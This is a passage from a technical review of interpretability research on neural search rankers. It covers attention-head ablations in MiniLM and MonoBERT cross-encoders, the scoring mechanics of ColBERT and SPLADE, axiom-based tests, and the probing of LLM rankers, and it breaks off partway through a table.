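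They also blocked attention in every head from the first layer up to a chosen layer, then measured ranking quality. Blocking attention among the document tokens had little effect until about layer 7 in MiniLM, layer 9 in MonoBERT-large and somewhat earlier in MonoBERT-base. Even when they blocked it in all layers, the ranking stayed well above random. When they blocked all attention within and between the query and the document, every model fell to random order or below on the in-domain queries. On the out-of-domain queries, the MonoBERT models kept part of their quality, perhaps because [CLS] can compare the query and the document itself.

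It is less clear whether information must flow from the query to the document or from the document to the query. In a 2025 study of MonoBERT, Vast and colleagues blocked the flow in one direction at a time, across all layers. The intact model had an nDCG@10 of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a random order.

| Blocked information | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| From document to query | 0.80 |
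| From query to document | 0.79 |
| Within the query | 0.78 |
| Within the document | 0.67 |
| From all tokens to the query | 0.66 |
| From all tokens to the document | 0.62 |
| From all tokens to [CLS] | 0.48 |

The 2025 study concludes that information from query to document matters and questions the importance of the opposite direction, while the 2026 study treats the two as equally important. The gap between 0.79 and 0.80 is too small to settle this, especially as neither drop from 0.81 was statistically significant. Each direction may be able to replace the other, since the model can still record a match at the query word if it fails to record it at the document word. Blocking both directions while leaving attention within each text intact would show whether the model needs the exchange between query and document. The broader ablation in the 2026 study also blocks attention within the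 texts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that exchange.

Vast and colleagues have since used the stages to design MICE, a faster cross-encoder that keeps only the most important directions. They report much lower latency and better out-of-domain ranking. This is evidence that a cross-encoder can do without the other directions, but existing cross-encoders may still use them.

### Matching heads in all three models

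To find matching heads, Vast and colleagues took the highest attention weight that each query token gives to any document token and averaged these maxima over the query. They did the same for attention from document to query, then compared relevant passages with easy negatives for the same queries. In each model, some heads had much higher maxima for relevant passages, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Heads that matched in one direction generally also matched in the other.

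They also measured whether each head's attention was concentrated on a few tokens, and what share of its attention to the other text went to identical tokens. A head that concentrates on identical tokens when the passage is relevant probably detects exact matches. They suggest that a head detects semantic matches if its attention is concentrated on non-identical tokens.

| Model | Layers where most matching heads lie | Exact matches, for example | Semantic matches, for example |
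|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 1 to 10 | 4.9, 7.9 | 9.2 |
| MonoBERT-base | 1 to 10 | 3.0, 4.3 | 8.2, 9.9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 9 to 23 | 11.13, 15.13 | 15.9, 17.9 |

Exact matching tends to happen in earlier layers than semantic matching, but the two overlap. In MonoBERT-large, for example, heads 15.13 and 15.9 are in the same layer. One would expect this order, since the model needs context to recognise that two different words mean the same thing in a particular passage.

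The evidence for semantic matching is indirect, because the test doesn't measure similarity in meaning. Attention from "snow" to "snowed" counts as semantic, although a search engine that strips word endings would treat the two as the same word. A head that attends to the word next to an exact match would also count. Vast and colleagues (2025) found the same order in MonoBERT by similar means, so their result has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues tested semantic matching more directly by correlating attention with embedding similarity, but only in MiniLM.

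The heads were harder to distinguish when Vast and colleagues compared relevant passages with hard negatives. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM and 4.3 and 8.2 in MonoBERT-base still stood out, but 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large did not. The researchers say that the heads in the large model are misled by lexical similarity. But a head that detects shared words should also respond to them in a non-relevant passage, so any failure to tell a hard negative from a relevant passage would lie in a later part of the model. The experiment counted only passages that the model had classified correctly, so the large model must have rejected these hard negatives despite the matching words.

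### How a head can match words

Both studies propose an explanation for the matching. Before softmax (the step that turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to one), the score for token $i$ attending to token $j$ is, apart from a scaling factor, $E_i^{T}WE_j$. Here $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the tokens' vectors, and the *query-key matrix* $W$ combines two of the head's weight matrices. Vast and colleagues split the vector of a query token into $\bar q+x_i+a_i$, where $\bar q$ is the part common to all queries, $x_i$ is the token's meaning and $a_i$ is a remainder. They split a document token's vector into $\bar d+y_j+b_j$ in the same way. The score becomes

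$$E_i^{T}WE_j=\bar q^{T}W\bar d+x_i^{T}Wy_j+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the head's general tendency to attend from query to document, regardless of the words. The second depends on the two words, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. A matching head should have a large first term, a second term that is high for similar words, and a small $\varepsilon$.

To test the second term, the researchers decomposed $W$ by singular value decomposition into $\sum_k\sigma_k u_k v_k^{T}$ and calculated $\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k\cdot v_k$. This sum is the trace of $W$, the total of its diagonal entries. A large trace indicates that a head gives higher scores to tokens similar to the attending token. For example, if $W$ is the two-dimensional identity matrix, the trace is 2, and the token $(1,0)$ scores 1 with an identical token and 0 with $(0,1)$. If $W$ swaps the two coordinates, the trace is 0 and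 the two scores are reversed.

Most of the matching heads had a high trace and favoured attention across the texts. Some did not, and the researchers acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. It also depends on $\varepsilon$ being small, which they did not verify for individual heads.

Anyone repeating the test on another ranker should check the formula for the first term. Both studies calculate $\bar q^{T}W\bar d-\bar d^{T}W\bar d$. Under the 2026 study's definition of $W$, this compares a query token's attention to the document with a document token's attention to the document. But softmax normalizes each token's attention across its own possible targets, so the comparison for a query token should be $\bar q^{T}W\bar d-\bar q^{T}W\bar q$. The 2025 study by Vast and colleagues defines $W$ the other way round, so there the expression correctly compares a document token's attention to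 the query with its attention to the document. The problem may therefore be only a slip in notation.

### Agreement with the BM25 circuit

Vast and colleagues ranked the attention heads of each model by NIG. In MiniLM, the top eight (4.9, 1.7, 2.1, 5.7, 7.9, 6.5, 5.9 and 3.1) are all among the 13 matching heads in Lu and colleagues' BM25 circuit, but the next two (2.10 and 7.1) are not. A random ranking would put only about one of the 13 in the top ten. Lu and colleagues found these heads by path patching on artificially altered passages, whereas Vast and colleagues computed NIG on judged queries and passages from many domains, so the agreement is strong evidence that the heads matter in this model.

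The two methods' results overlap less for the rest of the circuit. NIG's top ten heads include none of Lu and colleagues' four relevance scoring heads, which carry the signal to [CLS] in layer 10, and neither of the two heads that spread the signal within the query. NIG sums a head's attributions over all tokens, which may favour heads that act at many positions over heads that act mainly at [CLS]. If so, a NIG shortlist is a good way to look for matching heads in another ranker but could miss the heads that pass their signal on.

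No one has traced a comparable circuit in either MonoBERT model. We can only check whether the heads with the highest NIG scores also stand out in the attention analysis, and whether the masks let those heads attend in at least one direction between query and document.

| Model | Top ten heads that stand out in the attention analysis | Top ten heads that the masks leave open between the texts |
|---|---|---|
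| MiniLM | 6 | 9 |
| MonoBERT-base | 4 | 8 |
| MonoBERT-large | 5 | 9 |

In MonoBERT-base, two of the four matching heads, 9.11 and 10.3, attend more from document to query when the passage is *non-relevant*. This leaves only two ordinary matching heads, 3.0 and 2.6, among the ten. All three models have matching heads, but the evidence that these heads dominate the computation is much stronger for MiniLM than for the other two.

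### When [CLS] becomes predictive

Vast and colleagues passed the [CLS] vector from each layer directly to the model's final classifier to see where the vector begins to carry a relevance judgement. Relevant and non-relevant passages got almost the same probabilities up to about layer 7 in MiniLM and about layer 18 in MonoBERT-large. In MonoBERT-base, the probabilities separated at about layer 3, after which the classifier's output was close to the final prediction.

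The classifier was trained only on the last layer. If it separates the passages at layer 3, the [CLS] vector must already contain information related to relevance. But if it fails at layer 6 of MiniLM, the information may be absent or in a form that the classifier can't detect. The early result for MonoBERT-base is therefore more reliable than the late results for the other two models.

The researchers also used *linear discriminant analysis*, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of vectors. They applied it to [CLS], each of the first six query tokens and the average of the document tokens. In MiniLM, all of these separated the relevance levels better in later layers. In MonoBERT-large, the steady improvement was mainly at [CLS]. MonoBERT-base was in between, with steady improvement at [CLS] and some improvement in the query and document tokens in the late layers.

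They conclude that MiniLM computes relevance in the query and document tokens before passing it to [CLS], while MonoBERT-large passes less processed signals to [CLS] and refines them there. The classifier test supports this for the large model. At layers 20 and 21, the output of its feed-forward layers at [CLS] starts to separate relevant from non-relevant passages before the residual stream does. This suggests that the feed-forward layers do part of the relevance computation after the information reaches [CLS].

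Both analyses used only passages that the model classified correctly, and the discriminant analysis also weighted each example by the predicted probability minus 0.5. They therefore describe how the models reach correct and fairly confident judgements. The models may work differently when they make mistakes, which are often more informative for improving a ranker.

The results for MonoBERT-base also seem to conflict with the ablations. The researchers blocked all tokens from sending information to [CLS], starting at the first layer and extending the block to later ones. The model's ranking got worse only when the block reached the last few layers. They take this as evidence that [CLS] takes in relevance information only at the end, but the classifier test places the change at layer 3.

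The two results are compatible if [CLS] can receive the same information at more than one layer. Suppose [CLS] normally picks up a matching signal at layer 3, and the signal also stays in the query tokens. If a block covers layers 0 to 8, [CLS] can still read the signal at layer 9, and the ranking hardly changes. The classifier test indicates at which layers the information is present, and the ablation indicates the last layer at which [CLS] can receive it and still preserve the ranking. Neither test shows at which layer the intact model transfers the information it relies on. Activation patching of [CLS] at successive layers, using diagnostic pairs, would measure that more directly.

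### How stable are the important components?

Vast and colleagues listed the top 1 per cent of components by NIG for each dataset. They then compared the list of components with the highest average attribution across datasets to the list of those in the top 1 per cent for every dataset. For MiniLM, the two lists had similar lengths in each layer on the six out-of-domain datasets. For the MonoBERT models, almost no component was in the top 1 per cent for every dataset. The researchers conclude that MiniLM has a more consistent mechanism.

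This may overstate the difference, because a fixed cut-off is sensitive to small changes. If 50 neurons have nearly equal attributions and the cut-off admits 20 of them, slight variation between datasets could produce quite different lists, even though each neuron's importance has barely changed. This is likely if the MonoBERT models have more parameters than they need and spread the same computation over parallel paths, as Vast and colleagues suggest. Correlating the attributions of all components between datasets would be a better test.

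The masks give some support to the idea of parallel routes. They left open about 9 per cent of the attention directions in MiniLM, 15 per cent in MonoBERT-base and 21 per cent in MonoBERT-large. But the researchers used the same training settings for all three and chose a separate cut-off for each by hand. The higher percentage for MonoBERT-large may also reflect the difficulty of training its masks.

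The evidence does not show that in-domain and out-of-domain predictions rely on disjoint sets of neurons. The researchers compared the components important on all six out-of-domain datasets with those important on all ten datasets. Adding datasets can only remove components, so the second list must be a subset of the first. Some components would probably drop out whatever the domain of the added datasets, and those that remain are important in both settings. The later analyses found much the same flow of information and the same matching heads in both.

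### Does MiniLM respond to non-relevance?

Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may base its score on signs that a passage is irrelevant, and assign a high score when it detects none. They drew this idea from an ablation that prevented [CLS] from receiving anything except its own vector in every layer. Surprisingly, MiniLM kept about 80 per cent of its original nDCG@10, whereas a random order would keep only about a third.

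The researchers trace this to an information leak in their method. They set the blocked attention weights to zero after softmax had divided the attention among the tokens. For example, if the attention weight from [CLS] to itself is 0.6 when the passage is relevant and 0.3 when it isn't, zeroing the other weights doesn't change those values, so the [CLS] vectors still differ. If they had blocked the tokens before softmax, this weight would have been 1 for every passage, and every passage would have got the same score.

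Because of the leak, the ablation cannot show where MiniLM stores relevance. It does show that the self-attention weights of [CLS] alone must preserve the 80 per cent, because with every other input blocked, nothing else at that position can vary between passages. The leak also weakens the study's claim that MiniLM and MonoBERT-base may store relevance in the separator tokens. The evidence for that claim is that both models still ranked better than random when [CLS] could receive information only from itself and the separators. The attention weights on those tokens could have caused this even if the tokens themselves held no relevance information.

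In the next experiment, the researchers blocked all attention except that of [CLS] to itself, raised this weight by hand from 0 to 1, and recorded the predicted probability of relevance for a query and an unrelated document from MS MARCO. All three intact models had given this pair a probability near 0.

| Model | Correlation between the weight and the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.92 |
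| MonoBERT-base | 0.73, but the curve both rises and falls |
| MonoBERT-large | 0.14 |

MiniLM scored passages as more relevant when [CLS] attended more to itself. The researchers infer that [CLS] takes in signs of non-relevance when it attends to other tokens, and that the score rises when it attends to itself instead.

The experiment used only one query-document pair, but a different pair would have produced the same curve because [CLS] starts from the same vector for every input, no information from the text can reach it, and the experimenter sets the weight. The curve therefore describes the model's default behaviour without any text, and each correlation summarises a single curve. The curve can't show what MiniLM does with real passages, for which the weights differ between heads and layers and [CLS] also receives other information.

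The leak and the curve are more convincing together, because the leak shows that [CLS]'s attention to itself varies with relevance on real passages, and the curve shows that increasing this attention raises the score. If the same relation holds for the weights the model produces without intervention, [CLS] must generally attend to itself more when the passage is relevant. Researchers could check this by measuring those weights for relevant and non-relevant passages.

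Attention patterns also differ between the models. In MiniLM, heads 3.8 and 9.9 attend more strongly between the query and the passage when the passage is non-relevant. Their attention is concentrated on a few tokens that are not identical to the ones attending to them. Heads 9.10 and 10.11 show a similar pattern for attention from query to passage. MonoBERT-base has such heads only for attention from passage to query, and MonoBERT-large doesn't seem to have any. These patterns don't show that the heads lower the score. If they do, ablating the four MiniLM heads should raise the scores of non-relevant passages more than those of relevant ones.

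Vast and colleagues also examined a MiniLM cross-encoder trained on harder negatives, selected with the late-interaction model ColBERTv2. When only [CLS] self-attention was left, the model predicted "relevant" at every weight. They suggest that harder negatives may make a model rely more on signs of non-relevance. This is plausible, since a passage that shares most of the query's words has to be rejected for some other reason. But the retrained model's score no longer depends much on the self-attention weight, and that dependence is what first suggested the hypothesis.

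A default of "relevant" may also mean little. With a single negative, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\text{loss}=\ln\left(1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)}\right)$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of the relevant and the non-relevant passage. Scores of 5 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −3. Training with such a loss doesn't determine where zero lies, so it doesn't determine whether an empty input should count as relevant either. Binary cross-entropy does, because it ties a score of zero to a probability of one half. If the two MiniLM versions were trained with a loss that depends only on score differences, their defaults could simply reflect where training happened to leave the scale.

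The strongest version of the hypothesis, that MiniLM doesn't use evidence of relevance at all, is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' ablation, which showed that MiniLM needs its matching heads to give a high score. If a missing match counts as a sign of non-relevance, the hypothesis only restates what the matching heads do. It becomes a separate claim only if some component lowers the score for another reason, such as a conflict between what the user is searching for and what the passage is about.

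### Size, pre-training or fine-tuning?

Vast and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences. MiniLM was trained to imitate another model's attention, which may have made its attention patterns more consistent. BERT's sentence-pair task uses the [CLS] vector, which may have encouraged the MonoBERT models to collect relevance information there. Building a relevance judgement in a single token may take many layers, so shallower models would spread the work over the query and document tokens. MonoBERT-large's main matching heads didn't separate relevant passages from hard negatives, which the researchers attribute to the model's simpler loss.

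Three models are too few to separate these possible explanations. Pre-training alone can't determine when [CLS] becomes predictive, since this happens at about layer 3 in MonoBERT-base and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, which is later even relative to the model's depth. The researchers leave open why MonoBERT-base relies less on [CLS] than MonoBERT-large. Depth, vector size and loss are all possible reasons. They also examined only one trained copy of each model in the main comparison, so they can't tell how much copies of MonoBERT-base trained from different random seeds would differ.

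Comparing the two MiniLM versions comes closest to testing the effect of fine-tuning alone, and they behaved differently in the self-attention experiment. Some of the differences between MiniLM and MonoBERT may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than size or pre-training. Vast and colleagues expect the broad stages to recur in newer encoders such as ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, but they tested none of them and don't expect every model to carry out each stage in the same way.

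## Do late-interaction and sparse retrievers rely on the same signals?

Late-interaction models and learned sparse retrievers compute their scores by summing contributions from individual tokens or vocabulary terms, so researchers can interpret part of the score without patching. Most research on ColBERT and SPLADE has analysed this final sum rather than the attention heads that feed it.

### How ColBERT scores a passage

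ColBERT gives each token a vector of length 1. For each query token, it finds the highest dot product with any passage token, then adds up these maxima:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\, q_i\cdot d_j$$

This operation is called MaxSim. With invented similarities, the two snowfall passages might score as follows:

| Query token | Best match in the 75 cm passage | Best match in the thirty-inches passage |
|---|---|---|
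| average | "average", 0.90 | "typical", 0.60 |
| snowfall | "snowfall", 0.95 | "snow", 0.80 |
| nyc | "NYC", 0.95 | "York", 0.80 |
| **Score** | **2.80** | **2.20** |

*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that MaxSim would reduce to keyword matching if identical tokens had a similarity of 1 and all others 0. The score would be the number of query tokens that appear in the passage, and repeating a token in the passage would not raise it. MaxSim also has no IDF weight. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) notes that MaxSim treats every query token as equally informative, and adds a trained component with 129 parameters to weight them. Without such an addition, ColBERT can respond to term frequency or rarity only through the vectors it compares.

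MaxSim also affects how a ranker treats length. In a causal encoder, where tokens attend only to earlier ones, text added at the end leaves the existing vectors unchanged, so each query token's maximum similarity can only stay the same or rise. LNC1 requires that an extra non-query word never raise the score, but here adding one at the end can never lower it. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, tested four models on 649 queries and about 57,000 passages. The longer a passage was, the more including it harmed a causal late-interaction model's ranking, while a causal single-vector model showed no such bias. Two bidirectional late-interaction models showed it only for very short and very long passages. The two causal models also differ in training, but the bias is in the direction that the MaxSim formula predicts.

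Edy and colleagues also checked whether MaxSim discards useful information by ignoring all but the best match for each query word. For queries whose relevant passage had missed the top ten, they compared that passage's similarities below the best match with those of non-relevant passages. The relevant passages had no consistent advantage across datasets. Counting additional good matches for a query word therefore doesn't seem to help identify relevant passages, at least in the two models they examined.

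### How SPLADE weights terms

SPLADE uses BERT's word-prediction layer, which gives every vocabulary term $j$ a raw value $z_{ij}$ at each token $i$ of the text. The term's weight is

$$w_j=\max_i\,\ln\bigl(1+\max(0,z_{ij})\bigr)$$

and the score is the sum of $w_j^{q}\,w_j^{d}$ over the vocabulary. If the raw values for "snow" at three tokens are −2, 0.5 and 3, the logarithm turns them into 0, 0.41 and 1.39, and SPLADE keeps 1.39. Suppose this is the weight of "snow" in the thirty-inches passage, where "york" has 1.20. If SPLADE expands the query with "snow" at 1.00 and "york" at 0.80, these two terms contribute $1.00\times1.39+0.80\times1.20=2.35$, although the passage contains none of the query words. Because SPLADE takes a maximum, repeating a word adds nothing directly here either.

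In both models, a researcher can delete one term from the sum and know exactly how much the score falls. The same is possible with a dimension of a bi-encoder's vector, but that dimension doesn't correspond to a particular token. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, counts the visible contribution of each token pair as an advantage of late interaction.

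The vectors used to compute the sum are still hard to interpret, because attention has already mixed information from other words into them. Removing the contribution of "snowfall" from the sum doesn't remove its influence on the vectors for "average" and "nyc". Another survey, *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), explains that ColBERT also pads its queries with [MASK] tokens. Some of its query vectors therefore don't correspond to any written word. Finding out how the network computes all these vectors still requires patching or a similar method.

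### What ColBERT matches

In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) used ColBERT's sum of per-word contributions to study which query words matter. They removed the padding and two marker tokens, which barely changed ranking quality, and had ColBERT reorder up to 1,000 BM25 results per query. They then deleted one word's contribution at a time and measured how similar the new ranking was to the old one, giving more weight to the top results. Deleting rarer words tended to change the ranking more (a correlation of −0.4 between IDF and similarity). They conclude that ColBERT implicitly captures IDF, but this correlation accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation.

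Part of the relation also comes from the tokenizer, which splits rare words into more pieces and so gives them more terms in the sum. Among the rarest words, the relation largely disappeared. One reason may be that BM25 selected the candidates, and if nearly all of them contain a word, deleting its contribution hardly affects their order. Another is that a different query word can carry the same meaning. In "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the passages, so its contribution shouldn't be read as evidence about the preposition.

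To measure exact matching, Formal and colleagues took a query word's average similarity when its best match was the same word and subtracted its average when the best match was a different word. This difference correlated with IDF at 0.67. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the difference was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". These values are again sums over word pieces, so the tokenizer probably strengthens this correlation too.

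Their explanation is that a rare word's vector changes little with context, while a common word's vector takes on the meaning of its surroundings. To test this, they collected all the vectors for each token, applied singular value decomposition and divided the largest singular value by the sum of all singular values. A high ratio means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The ratio correlated with IDF at 0.77, this time for single tokens, which avoids the problem of word pieces.

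However, the ratio also depends on the number of vectors. A token that occurs once has a ratio of 1, while four perpendicular vectors of equal length give 0.25 and a hundred give 0.01. Rare tokens usually have fewer vectors, so their ratios could be higher even if context affected them just as much, and the researchers don't report using equal numbers of occurrences. They found a weaker effect in BERT before fine-tuning, but they compared BERT's 768-dimensional vectors with ColBERT's 128-dimensional ones. More dimensions allow more singular values, which alone can lower the ratio. The explanation is plausible, but it needs a test with equal numbers of occurrences and dimensions.

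### SPLADE's odd terms

A term in SPLADE's output has a readable name, but the name may not indicate what the term does. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, cite the query "androgen receptor define", which SPLADE expanded with high weights for "is", "the" and a comma. They call an expansion term "wacky" if it has little importance, measured by frequency and IDF, in the documents the ranker retrieves. This definition depends on use in the text rather than meaning, so a good synonym that those documents do not contain would also count as wacky.

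Polyakov and colleagues removed the wackiest terms from the query expansions and compared the effect with removing the same number of random terms. On MS MARCO, removing large numbers of wacky terms hurt retrieval more than random removal did for SPLADE-v3, especially in the top ten, but not for SPLADE-v2. On ten BEIR datasets, removing wacky terms generally did no more damage than removing random ones, except on Quora. They suggest that the terms store signals specific to the training dataset. But they matched the number of terms removed, not their total weight. If SPLADE-v3 uses its wacky terms more often or weights them more heavily than average, removing them takes away more of the query than removing random terms does.

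They also retrained SPLADE-v2 under different conditions, which gives more direct evidence on whether features recur. A version with a different sparsity penalty shared several of the wackiest terms with the standard version, including the names "edmund", "mira" and "hagen". In a version with the same architecture but trained on Natural Questions, the wackiest terms were mostly non-Latin characters and symbols. In a version that started from ModernBERT, they were mostly capital letters and short word beginnings.

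SPLADE models with the same vocabulary have dimensions with the same names, whereas attention heads have only arbitrary numbers. But these results show that matching names aren't enough to align two SPLADE models. Polyakov and colleagues observed informally that "Pedro" can encode concepts related to Latin America, and a retrained model might not use it this way. A replication would have to test what a term does in each model.

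### Term matching in six retrievers

To compare models with different internals, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, looked only at which documents each one retrieves. They measured a query term's importance by the Robertson–Sparck Jones weight:

$$\text{RSJ}_t=\ln\frac{p(t\mid R)\,\bigl(1-p(t\mid\neg R)\bigr)}{\bigl(1-p(t\mid R)\bigr)\,p(t\mid\neg R)}$$

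Here $p(t\mid R)$ is the share of relevant documents that contain the term, and $p(t\mid\neg R)$ is the share among the others. They calculated the weight first from human judgements and then by treating the ranker's top 100 documents as the relevant ones. If "snowfall" occurs in 80 per cent of relevant documents, half of the top 100 and 1 per cent of the rest, the two weights are 5.98 and 4.60. The difference of −1.39 means that the ranker retrieves too few documents with the word.

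The table shows the average difference for queries similar to the training data and for two new collections, one biomedical and one financial. The last column shows each system's implied weight for "legionella" in one query, for which the weight derived from the judgements was 14.85.

| Retriever | Familiar queries | New collections | "legionella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bi-encoder | −0.26 | −0.38 | 10.63 |
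| TAS-B | −0.07 | −0.17 | – |
| ColBERT | 0.03 | 0.18 | 13.65 |
| SPLADE | 0.03 | 0.30 | 13.42 |
| BM25 | Positive | 0.83 | 15.08 |

The sixth system, doc2query-T5, adds generated queries to documents before BM25 scores them, and the researchers left it out of the tests on new collections.

ColBERT and SPLADE have the same average error on familiar queries, although they compute their scores differently. This is limited evidence that they agree, because positive and negative errors cancel in an average. The two models also differed on words that appear in fewer than ten training queries. nDCG@10 was lower on queries with such words than on queries with important familiar words, by 0.38 for ColBERT and 0.11 for SPLADE. The rare-word group had only 37 queries, so the exact gap is uncertain. All the neural models also gave too little importance to terms that were much more common in the new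 collections than in MS MARCO. Formal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn a term importance specific to the training dataset.

### Axiom tests of whole rankers

Before researchers looked for axioms inside rankers, they tested whether the rankers' scores satisfied them. In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022, first presented in 2020) searched real documents for pairs that fit nine axioms. A DistilBERT cross-encoder ordered 61 per cent of the TFC1 pairs as the axiom requires, compared with 99 per cent for query likelihood. It did no better than chance on most of the other axioms, including those for semantic matching. Yet it ranked documents better than query likelihood did, with an nDCG of 0.36 against 0.26.

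Câmara and Hauff conclude that the axioms are unsuitable for analysing BERT, but their results may instead reflect the document pairs they used. In their own check of pairs that included a document judged relevant, the order required by TFC1 agreed with the relevance judgements in 91 per cent of cases, but the order required by STMC1 agreed in only 44 per cent. Real documents that differ in word counts or average similarity also differ in many other ways that a good ranker should respond to. The later patching studies added a word to otherwise identical passages and found heads in TAS-B and MiniLM that respond to query-word matches.

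*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) used both natural pairs and edited documents. For each pair, a ranker gets 1 if it scores the document with more occurrences, or the edited document, clearly higher, −1 if it scores the other document clearly higher, and 0 if the scores are close. The table shows the averages of these values.

| Test | BM25 | EPIC | BERT cross-encoder | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
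| More query-word occurrences, same length | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Stop words and punctuation removed | 0.00 | −0.94 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Document replaced by the query | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Non-relevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

EPIC, like SPLADE, encodes the query and document separately as weights over the vocabulary. EPIC and the cross-encoder it is compared with start from the same BERT model, and both were trained on MS MARCO. The two models respond almost equally to term frequency, but removing stop words and punctuation nearly always lowers EPIC's score, while it raises the cross-encoder's score more often than it lowers it. MacAvaney and colleagues infer that architecture matters as well as the underlying language model.

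### When classical features reproduce ColBERT's ranking

Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT-IR*, tried to explain ColBERT's output without examining its internals, using 26 classical features such as BM25, IDF measures and the positions of matches. On 48,250 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, they fitted one model to predict ColBERT's scores and another to predict how it ranks passages. The first explained about 28 per cent of the variance in the scores, while the second reached an NDCG@5 of 0.99. Sukherman and colleagues conclude that ColBERT's ranking can largely be recovered from classical signals and that its neural part mainly affects the size of the scores.

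The pairs come from 9,650 queries with only five passages each, so NDCG@5 covers the entire list and no order can leave out a good passage. The researchers give 0.59 as the score for a random order, which is correct if exactly one passage counts as relevant, since the metric's weights for the five positions (1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39) average 0.59. But they don't define the relevance values they used. If those values are ColBERT's own scores, a random order would score much higher. With scores of 28, 26, 25, 24 and 22, for example, it would average 0.97, and the exact reverse of ColBERT's order would get 0.95.

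Their other measure of order, the average rank correlation within a query ($\tau$), was only 0.38, so the features don't come close to preserving ColBERT's order perfectly. Five passages form ten pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.38 means that about 69 per cent of the pairs are in ColBERT's order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is compatible with the NDCG@5 result even if only one passage counts as relevant. A model that always put ColBERT's top passage first and shuffled the other four would have an NDCG@5 of 1 and an average $\tau$ of 0.4.

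The contrast between order and score also has a simpler explanation than a division of labour inside ColBERT. Scores vary between queries and between passages for the same query, but only the variation between passages affects a ranking. The most important features for predicting scores were IDF measures of the query, which are the same for all five passages. The 28 per cent therefore partly reflects how well the features predict which queries receive high scores.

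Even if two retrievers' scores agreed perfectly, they could still rely on different signals. Suppose three query words are equally rare, and four passages of average length contain three, two, one and none of them, once each. BM25 and the keyword version of MaxSim rank these passages identically, with perfectly correlated scores. But repeating a query word in the first passage raises its BM25 score and leaves its keyword MaxSim score unchanged. The original four passages couldn't have revealed this difference because none of them repeats a query word.

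Sukherman and colleagues acknowledge that their fit doesn't show that ColBERT computes classical signals. A more informative test would be to fit the features to ordinary passages, then check whether they predict how ColBERT's score changes when a query word is repeated. Patching ColBERT's heads on the same diagnostic pairs could then show whether it links repeated words as TAS-B does.

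## What do large language models encode and use when they rank?

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 200 times as large as the MiniLM cross-encoder, so testing each of its attention heads takes correspondingly more computation. To study how such models rank, researchers have therefore mostly used probes, patching on small samples, and measurements of which passages the heads attend to. Their results agree on several points across model families, but it is less clear whether the models use everything these methods detect.

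### How a decoder-only model ranks

Most current large language models are *decoder-only* transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Re³Rank* (2026), a paper on reranking with attention heads, defines the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ as

$$A_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}\ \text{ for } j\le t,\qquad A_{t,j}=0\ \text{ for } j>t$$

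where $q_t$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors and $d_h$ is their dimension.

Under this rule, a token at the front of a decoder-only model's input can attend only to itself, so its vector would be the same for every query and passage. It therefore can't serve the purpose of BERT's [CLS], which can attend to the whole text from the first layer. Rankers instead read their result from the last token, the only one that can attend to everything. Unlike [CLS], this token receives vectors for the first text, whether query or passage, that don't depend on the second. The model can therefore match the two texts only in the vectors of the second text or of the tokens after both. *HeadRank* (2026) gives this as the reason for placing documents before the query when a method measures attention from query words to documents.

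A *pointwise* ranker scores each passage separately. RankLlama, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, computes the score by applying a linear layer to the last token's final vector. An unmodified model can instead be asked whether the passage is relevant, with the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits used as the score. A *pairwise* ranker compares two passages at a time, so covering every pair among 100 passages takes 4,950 comparisons. A *listwise* ranker takes the whole list and writes out an order. *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also describes *setwise* ranking, in which the model repeatedly picks the best passage from a small set.

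### Probing four fine-tuned rankers

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, studied four pointwise rankers: the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLlama, and two that they fine-tuned similarly from Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. All four were trained on MS MARCO. They rank about equally well, with an nDCG@10 of 0.74 to 0.76 on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning queries, compared with 0.51 for BM25.

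The researchers took 500 MS MARCO queries and the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest for each. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream after the feed-forward sublayer and averaged it over the tokens to get one vector per query-passage pair. For each layer, they fitted separate linear probes for 19 features from MSLR, a Microsoft dataset of hand-designed ranking features. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

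| Feature | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered query terms (number and ratio) | How many query words, or what share of them, occur in the passage | 0.95 to 0.98 in all four rankers |
| Mean normalised term frequency | Occurrences divided by passage length, averaged over the query words | Above 0.85 in RankLlama 7B |
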